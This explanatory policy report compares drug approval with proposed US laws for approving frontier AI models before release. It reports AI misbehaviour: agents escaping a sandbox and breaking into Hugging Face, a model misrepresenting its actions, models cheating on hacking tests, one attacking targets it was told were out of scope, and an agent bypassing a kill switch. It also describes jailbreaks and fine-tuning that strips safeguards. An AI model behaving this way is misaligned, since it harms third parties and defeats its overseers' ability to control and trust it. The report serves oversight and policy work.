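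The developer of a frontier model can describe its intended use as general assistance, which gives a reviewer very little information and doesn't stop a customer from using it for hacking. Laws aimed at general models can also miss dangerous specialised ones. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model trained only on genetic sequences would probably not be covered, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

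### Before training

The earliest point at which to control a model is before its training run starts. Requiring permission at this stage could prevent a dangerous model from being built, so nobody could steal or misuse it. The authority could check compliance by watching large data centres, which are hard to hide. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill defined a covered data centre as one that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a site would take less than 12 days to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would apply even earlier, to the data centres themselves.

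An authority deciding before training would have no model to examine. It could review the developer's security, its plans and the results from smaller models, but it could not reliably predict from these what a much larger model would do. Its decision would resemble a licence more than an approval. The authority could also require the developer to pause during training and test the partly trained model before continuing.

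### Internal use and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Without human direction, agents built on those models, at least one of which OpenAI had not released, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to an account on Rep. Lieu's website.

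A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this breach, because the model was still being used only inside OpenAI. The case shows that people outside the company can be harmed before a model is released, though a single case can't show how much harm arises at that stage.

The agents' escape also complicates the case for approval, because it happened during a test of dangerous capability, the kind of test an approval authority would ask for. More testing could mean more chances of escape. The remedy would be to regulate the conditions of testing, for example by requiring the authority to approve how the test computers are isolated before any hacking trial began. A developer would then need a separate approval before its staff used the model for ordinary work. This would be closer to drug law, in which regulators review the trial plan before the first volunteer takes a dose.

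Neither of the main House bills would have required permission for the test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. Lieu could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached another company's computers. But the model was unreleased and had no customers or revenue, so the coverage criteria might still exclude it.

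The FRONTIER Act goes further. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks, normally every three months. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model. But the bill allows an emergency order only when there is an imminent risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face may well not meet that threshold. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing to add language to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

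Developers use each new model to help build the next, so requiring approval before internal use would slow their research as well as their sales. It would also be harder to enforce than approval before release, since a company can start using a model without anyone outside noticing.

### Release

Release is much easier to police because the model and its safeguards are close to final by then, and customers can see when the model becomes available. The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release. The NSA would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Commerce would write the rules for covered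 models, so the bill's reach would depend on choices like those above.

A law also has to define release, because companies often start with a few selected customers. The June executive order asks for government access up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", and so before a limited launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Outside experts need that exception to test models. An approval law would have to limit the exception, or a company could avoid approval by signing up 100,000 customers as testers.

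### When a changed model is a new one

Unlike a pill, an AI product keeps changing after it goes on sale. It consists of the model's parameters, the instructions and filters around them, and any tools the model can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The company can change all of these within a week. It can also let customers fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. A model that was harmless when it could only answer questions could do damage once it can send emails and spend money, even if its parameters haven't changed.

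Approval of one version would therefore offer little assurance about the next unless the law defined which changes matter. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply but misses changes that matter but take little computing power. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

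The FRONTIER Act instead defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or allowing fine-tuning, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is somewhat circular, because someone has to assess the change to know whether it requires a new assessment. Commerce would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

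An authority could also use test results to decide when a changed model needs new approval. It would approve a model within stated limits, and the developer would rerun the tests after each change and return for approval if the scores fell outside those limits, much as medical device makers do under a change control plan. Giving the model a new tool would require separate tests, since its scores in a chat window are weak evidence of what it can do with a browser.

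Reviewing every change would be unworkable. Gottheimer's bill calls for review after substantial modifications and allows 30 days for each, so if monthly updates counted as substantial, a model would be under review almost all the time. Some updates also make a model safer, and waiting for permission to install them would leave users exposed to the risks they reduce. Drug law already lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA, and an AI law could treat changes that only tighten safeguards similarly.

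### Open weights

An authority that wrongly approved a hosted model could order the developer to add filters or withdraw it. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open release removes most chances to correct a mistaken approval.

The reviewer would therefore have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and examine what the model can do without them. The review would also have to allow for later improvements, because people will fine-tune the model and connect it to tools that don't exist yet. A model that is safe enough to sell through a monitored service might not be safe enough to publish. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this difference. Under the Act, releasing the weights counts as a substantial modification, so a developer that had already sold access would need to publish a new risk report. An approval law could go further and require a period of hosted use first, which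 would give the authority evidence from real customers while the model could still be withdrawn.

Refusing an open release also has drawbacks, because researchers can study open models in ways that hosted services don't allow, and smaller companies can use them without depending on a few large suppliers. Refusal is also less useful if a foreign developer has already published a similar model. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but private users could still download them.

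The hardest question for a reviewer is how much danger one more model adds. The FRONTIER Act disregards the risk from information that is already public in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not defend a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but it could also lead an authority to block an American model when equally capable foreign ones were available to download.

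## What evidence a developer would have to show

A drug company files the results of its trials, and reviewers judge them against a legal standard that decades of practice have made fairly clear. An authority for AI would have no such history, but it could start from tests that developers and government laboratories already run.

### What the file would contain

Before approving a model that can answer questions on any subject, write code and operate a web browser, the authority would want to know how much damage it could do without safeguards. To find out, testers run capability evaluations, in which they switch off the model's safeguards and set it dangerous or difficult tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a simulated company network.

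Some capability evaluations are uplift studies, in which researchers give one group of people the model and another only the internet, then compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one with non-experts. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virus experiment. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 per cent of the model group would have, with a margin of error from 24 to 47 per cent. Writing instructions is easier than following them, but AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

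The closest equivalent in drug development to testing a model for dangerous capabilities is testing a drug for toxicity in animals before any volunteer takes a dose. But unlike toxicity, which is a defect, a dangerous capability is often what customers are paying for. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief rob the bank.

The file would also report attempts to defeat the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that block harmful answers. In red-teaming, testers pose as criminals and look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request that gets past these protections. Ordinary drug trials include nothing similar, but the FDA expects somewhat similar tests when a manufacturer wants to describe an opioid tablet as hard to abuse. Laboratory technicians crush and dissolve the tablet to see how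 easily the drug comes out.

Models can cause harm even when no user intends it, so the developer would have to report on the model's own behavior, much as a drug company reports side effects. Testers give the model a legitimate task and record whether it lies about its work or exceeds its permissions. Such tests already influence releases. OpenAI held back a model in the autumn of 2026 after finding that it misrepresented its actions more often than earlier products and sometimes acted without asking the user, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. AISI notes that models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behavior in one is weaker evidence about ordinary use than a drug trial's results would be.

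Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The application would therefore describe who has access to the weights, how the developer would detect copying, and what happened when hired specialists tried to break in. Drug regulators ask for something similar when they inspect factories, and US law requires narcotics manufacturers to lock up their stock. Unlike stolen drugs, stolen weights can be copied without limit.

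Finally, the developer would have to connect all this evidence in what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from the operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A developer might claim in its safety case that the model will not help an amateur make a chemical weapon. If tests show that the model lacks the knowledge, the argument is short. If the model has the knowledge, the developer has to show that the filters withhold it, that staff would notice a customer trying to get around the filters, and that nobody can steal the weights. FDA reviewers also weigh a drug's benefits against its risks in a written argument, but they can usually base it on a few large trials. A safety case depends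 on more claims, and these may not be independent. If the filters and the staff each miss one attempt in 100, and their misses are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both, but an attacker who steals the weights can run the model without either safeguard.

### What a drug trial has and a model test lacks

A blood pressure pill treats a defined condition, and a doctor can measure whether that condition has improved. A general-purpose model has many uses, so a reviewer has no single outcome to weigh against the risks. Libnanews points out that a good result for one set of uses does not extend to the rest.

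Uplift studies have a control group, but choosing the right one is difficult. By the time a new model comes up for review, criminals already have last year's models, so a comparison with people who have only the internet exaggerates what the new model adds. A comparison with people who have the best rival model may show almost no difference, even if all the models together have made an attack much easier. The wider effects of a release have no control group. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital, they harm patients who have never used it, so withholding the model from a random half of the country would not create one.

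The closest thing a model has to a drug's dose is the amount of computing a user devotes to a task, which developers count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model that fails a task with few tokens may succeed with more. When AISI measured how much a model's hacking could improve with better software around it, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In late 2026 it had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network, and the median run used 73.1 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers who stopped at 2.5 million would probably have concluded that the model couldn't carry out the attack.

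The number of tokens a model needs to do something dangerous can also fall after approval. A model usually works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and breaks a task into steps. With its best scaffold, AISI's agent needed about 13 per cent of the tokens that an ordinary agent used to reach the same score. People can build better scaffolds without the developer's help, and they will keep doing so after the authority approves a model.

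Drug trials screen their volunteers, and doctors then prescribe the drug to broadly similar patients. An AI model, however, can be used by anyone with an account, including people who mean harm, and by other computer programs. Users also learn from one another, so a year after release they will be better at getting dangerous results from the model than the testers were.

### How many clean tests are enough

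Suppose testers send a model *n* harmful requests, drawn at random from those that real users will send, and the model refuses every one. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

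The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the result rules out | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Above about 22% | A typical number of runs for a long hacking test |
| 300 | Above 1% | A small phase 3 drug trial |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | A large phase 3 drug trial |
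| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | A day's work for a computer, if the requests are short |

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure (3/*n* = 1/10,000). If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a popular model that received a million harmful requests a day would answer about 100 of them.

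AI developers can test short requests much more cheaply than drug companies can recruit patients, but they lose this advantage on long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the simulated network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A developer that wanted 30,000 such runs, perhaps to show that its model never strays outside its instructions during a long job, would pay about $5 million and need about 460,000 hours of running time. It could run many at once, but someone would still have to check the records.

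The larger problem is that the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the same mix of requests that the model will receive in use. That is a fair approximation for accidents but not for deliberate misuse, because a criminal rewords a refused request, keeps whatever partly worked and tries again.

For example, suppose a model's safeguards fail only when a request contains one odd phrase that turns up once in a billion requests. A test of 30,000 random requests has about a 0.003 per cent chance of including it, and a test ten times as large has only about a 0.03 per cent chance. A criminal who finds the phrase after a day of searching can put it in every request and post it online, where thousands of others can copy it. The safeguards would then fail nearly every time for these users, although the model is unchanged and its measured failure rate was close to zero.

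An attacker can defeat the safeguards by trying repeatedly, even if each attempt is independent. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a program that makes 30,000 attempts, as many as the regulator needed to verify the rate, has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

For misuse, testers measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards. The American safety company UL rates safes in a similar way, by how many minutes a skilled team with tools needs to get in. Such a rating shows only how long one team took, and a cleverer team might be faster. Also, once a jailbreak is published, other users can repeat it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it, whereas the next burglar has to do the work of opening a safe again.

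### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

By the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak gets past a system's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. In two tests of biological safeguards six months apart, AISI's experts got past one system in 10 minutes using a known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the other. Developers defend most heavily against biological misuse, and safeguards in other areas were usually easier to get past.

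AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found that capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the company had put into them. An approval authority therefore couldn't assume that the most technically accomplished developer had the safest product.

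This unevenness persisted in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's red team had got the newest version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips in about six hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models and found that the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks differed more than a hundredfold between them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and $14,000 is a small sum for a criminal gang.

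With safeguards switched off, models have advanced faster than testers expected. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra attacked, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The model began with access to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research department's Windows computers. AISI had planted no route for it to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

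The calculation used above for failures also applies to successes. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds at least 78 per cent of the time under those conditions, which is enough to establish that it has the ability. Twelve failures in 12 runs by a weaker model would be less conclusive, because its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, and at that rate a patient attacker would need only a few more tries.

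Once every new model gets full marks on a test, the pass rate can no longer distinguish between them. Zero Energy still shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is quicker and cheaper than its predecessor, whose median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, but both models have the same pass rate. Other tests have also become too easy. On AISI's biology questions, models passed the average score of specialists with doctorates in 2024 and scored up to 60 per cent above it by 2025. If an authority wrote a particular test into its rules, the test might be obsolete before the first developer applied.

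Full marks on Zero Energy also don't mean that the model could break into any company. Help Net Security lists many caveats, including that the network was small, that no staff were watching for intruders, and that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. However, AISI thinks that larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

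Test scores can be too high or too low, and the errors don't cancel out. AISI raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks by improving the scaffold. Breaking a test's rules can inflate scores, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that five models did so in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs of AISI's hacking tests. A developer seeking approval would have a reason to test with a weak scaffold, which makes a model look safer. Drug companies have the opposite incentive on effectiveness, because a badly run trial may hide a benefit they need to prove.

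Tests of a model's own behavior are newer. AISI gave several OpenAI models a simulated security exercise with a limited set of targets and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside that set, using fake identities to deceive the simulated developers, and completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly that only the listed targets were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

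These figures come from a simulation without the safeguards in customers' versions, so they do not measure how often the released model would behave this way. But they show that an approval of GPT-5.5 would have been a poor guide to its successors. AISI designed the test partly from earlier incidents, and it says that detecting kinds of failure not seen in previous models remains an open technical problem. A test that looks for one kind of misbehavior may miss another. Drug trials have a modest advantage here because doctors record any health problem a volunteer develops, so they can notice a side effect that nobody predicted.

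Much of the evidence would come from the developer itself. Emma Hatheway objects to this in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), contrasting closed-door company testing with trials under the FDA's rules. She wants a network of university and non-profit institutes with their own computing power to repeat the companies' tests. But drug companies also run their own trials, and their results are credible because they must state the plan in advance, submit unfavourable studies and let inspectors see the records. An AI authority could impose the same duties and rerun a sample of the tests.

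Outside testers now depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not give AISI access to their new models. AISI has since published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI at least did not withhold everything. Under pre-approval, a developer that refused access would not have permission to release its model.

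### What the developer would have to prove

People who want more control over AI disagree about what standard a developer's evidence should meet. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, proposed two in the autumn of 2026. On a podcast in October, he said that companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their products were safe, and that convincing the FDA takes about $1 billion worth of work. In a *Guardian* interview on 3 November, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm". He compared the present approach, in which companies release models and face lawsuits later, to the handling of thalidomide.

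The November version of Hinton's rule is closer to drug law because it weighs benefits against harms. The FDA approves toxic chemotherapy drugs because they help patients with cancer, and a regulator that ignored benefits would have to refuse almost every useful model. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the product best and profits from it.

The good and the harm are hard to measure. A cancer patient takes both the benefit and the risk of a drug, and can refuse it. A model's benefits go mostly to its users and owners, while the victims of a cyberattack may be strangers who never agreed to the risk. Simply adding up expected benefits and harms can also lead to approving a gamble that few people would accept. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and carry a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so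 on average the model does far more good than harm.

A developer also couldn't give "very good statistical evidence" for that 1 per cent. Trials can estimate how often a tutoring program helps pupils, because thousands of pupils can use it while thousands of others go without, but they can't estimate the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. Hinton's standard would work better for particular uses, such as tutoring or medical advice, than for the catastrophic risks that worry him most.

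Others would test only for catastrophic capabilities and leave the benefits to the market. Most of the American bills that involve testing take roughly this approach, focusing on hacking and on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is the best place to start because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a real vulnerability. It is much harder to determine whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or encourage a user to harm himself.

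Zero Energy partly supports the argument. AISI could tell without dispute whether a model had taken control of the network, but it was less clear what the result meant for real companies. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A capability test is therefore better for triggering scrutiny than for deciding whether to approve a model. The authority would still have to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough for a model with that ability. The narrow standard also leaves out privacy, misinformation and other everyday harms, which Hatheway wants independent testers to examine.

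In their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise behind both standards. They argue that whether a model does harm depends mainly on who uses it, for what, and with what protections around it. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The email may look like an ordinary message from a bank or an employer, and the harm lies in the link and the sender's purpose. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the customer is a marketer or a thief, so testing the model alone will not find the danger, and training it to refuse such requests would mostly inconvenience honest people. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

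This is a serious objection to any certificate that simply calls a model safe. It is weaker against tests for particular capabilities, because some are dangerous in nearly any use. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for complete instructions for making a nerve agent, and the few who do can get them through a government laboratory. AISI found that developers may more easily prevent misuse of capabilities with few harmless applications, because blocking those capabilities affects ordinary users little. Hacking falls in between, since people who protect computer systems need many of the same skills as those who attack them.

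GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation are harder to fit with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because no user had asked for them. Context still mattered, since AISI had switched off the filters and given the model tools and a target. Both observations support examining a model together with its safeguards, its tools and the customers who will have access, and approving only that combination. This approach does not work for open weights, because the people who download them choose the safeguards and tools themselves.

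## Who decides, how fast, and with what power to refuse

Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to release it on 1 April. The model took control of a simulated company network in 4 of 12 runs with its safeguards off. When the safeguards were on, a red team needed nine hours to get hacking help from it. Specialists who have studied the results estimate a 1 to 10 per cent chance that someone will use the model to cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year, and they can't narrow that range by April.

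When the evidence can't settle how likely such an attack is, the model stays unreleased if the law requires the company to show that the chance is below 1 per cent, but goes on sale if the law requires an official to show that an attack is likely. The bills before Congress and a draft that Anthropic wrote differ mainly in who has the burden of proof, how long they have, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

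### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is the closest of these proposals to drug approval. The developer must first give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA then has 30 days, which may be extended by 30 more. MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The NSA might recommend stronger filters, or a first release to vetted security firms only. If the company in the example submitted its model on 2 March, the review could last until 1 May.

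The NSA would not have to show that an attack was coming, so uncertainty about the model would count against the developer, but only during the review. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The 1938 drug law had the same feature. The NSA might be tempted to restart the review period for a difficult model, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. Whether it could do so would depend on the bill's final text and on the regulations the bill requires the Commerce Department to write.

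Allowing release by default when the review deadline passes stops officials from blocking a model by ignoring it, and it gives the NSA a reason to finish on time. But an understaffed reviewer would let models through unexamined, most likely when several arrived at once. Congress could soften the default by letting a developer sell to only a limited group of customers after the deadline, until the NSA finished its review.

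Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November, and it is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not need permission, and its model would go on sale on 1 April unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order. The bill's June draft relied entirely on private audits after training, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted. The July bill kept the audits and added the emergency order.

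For the largest developers, a warning would probably come from an independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce licenses to assess a developer's safety work. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a warning.

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets out a two-stage process. In the first stage, the Secretary issues a provisional order after preliminarily determining that there is a danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

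If a provisional order took effect on 1 April, the developer would have until 11 April to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order would lapse by 16 May, so to keep the model off the market, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a second one would need materially different facts.

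The Secretary therefore has the burden of proof, but the developer can be delayed for up to six weeks. During that time, courts can review the order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained substantially on its output.

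It is unclear whether the model in the example would qualify. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the required harm. Under a literal reading, a 5 per cent chance of a billion-dollar attack might count from the day the model became available, even if nobody was planning one. A judge who gave "imminent" its everyday meaning would want signs that an attack was close. The bill sets no probability threshold.

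Because the harm must come from a single incident, twenty separate attacks costing $80 million each would not reach the threshold, even though they would total $1.6 billion. A fall in a victim's share price doesn't count as damage, so a breach could reduce a company's market value by billions and still not justify an order.

Another provision would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the procedure. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and Gottheimer's bill without aligning them, a developer could argue that the NSA had no power to hold back a model on that ground.

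The bill's July text would bar states from trying to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to obtain certification "or other approval" before release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes that the provision targeted.

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. If that wording reached the bill, a state might be able to adopt pre-approval by itself. Someone would still have to decide whether a given state law was more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed as unresolved.

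The changes reported so far concern state law, not the emergency order. By late November Trahan had not released a revised bill. Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the original bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has presented lawmakers with its own draft, the AEGIS Act. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The danger must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

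The main difference is that the government would need a judge's approval to stop a release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which drew on Politico's reporting, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. If the evaluator found that such a disaster might be about to happen, it would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release.

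In the example, the model would go on sale on 1 April unless Commerce had persuaded the judge by then. This could be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day when the evidence is ready. But a judge told that the chance of disaster within a year was between 1 and 10 per cent would probably not consider the disaster imminent.

A company spokesperson defended the draft in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, saying it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. Involving a judge would also prevent a Commerce Secretary from using safety as a pretext to punish a company that had offended the president.

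Tom's Hardware was more sceptical. It stressed how much harm would have to be at stake before the government could act, and asked whether the draft would keep a model from going out of control. It also noted that only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a release. This is a serious weakness if the Secretary is unwilling to act, and the Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. Under the draft, the NSA could not go to the judge itself, however serious its concerns. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Anthropic was also writing rules for itself and its competitors, although the draft would bind it more tightly than current federal law does.

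### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill mainly covers models already in use. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Stopping a system can be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it by hand.

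The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also counts some incidents with no minimum harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend.

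In the example, Homeland Security could do nothing on 1 April. If in June an agent built on the model ignored its instructions and locked a hospital chain's records, the department could order the company to shut the system down. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

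A delay by officials therefore has opposite effects under this bill and Gottheimer's. A missed deadline helps the developer if the NSA missed it but hurts the developer if Homeland Security did. Having delay count against the developer makes more sense after an incident, because people may already be in danger.

The bill is less clear about deliberate misuse. If a criminal used the model to lock the same hospital records, lawyers could dispute whether the conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator", since the criminal intended it.

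The U.S. House record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It is still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, Broadband Breakfast reports. Bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of all these proposals would have to reintroduce them.

### Hawley and Blumenthal, Sanders and Casar

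Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill was an early attempt to make release depend on cooperation with the government. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme and require developers to hand over details of a model's training and design before deploying it. A developer that handed over its results could then release the model, even if the evaluators were alarmed by what they found. Officials would at least know about the danger in advance and could ask Congress or a court for help.

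Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress establishes a federal agency to protect the public from AI, and it would bar the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include an AI's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

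The example model meets one of these criteria because it broke into a simulated network. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover this model and models that companies already sell. If a model had to meet all of them, the ban might cover none of today's models, and only the pause on development would affect the company.

Under this bill, the pause would continue indefinitely if Congress could not agree on an agency, whatever the evidence about any particular model. Supporters might welcome this because it would give the industry a strong reason to lobby for a regulator. Opponents of all regulation would have reason to block an agency under most bills, but blocking this one would prolong the pause. Even after creating the agency, Congress would have to decide whether to give it the power to approve models.

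Other Democrats have built on the proposal. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency and a ban on systems that design more capable successors. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models that can do this until Congress has put safeguards in place. It would also make it a crime for employees to deploy unauthorised systems.

### Which of these are pre-approval

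The table compares the proposals with drug approval.

| Procedure | Who has to do or show what | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market |
| American AI Security Act | The developer must submit the model and follow the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release after the deadline |
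| Hawley-Blumenthal | The developer must take part in an evaluation | A developer that has taken part may release |
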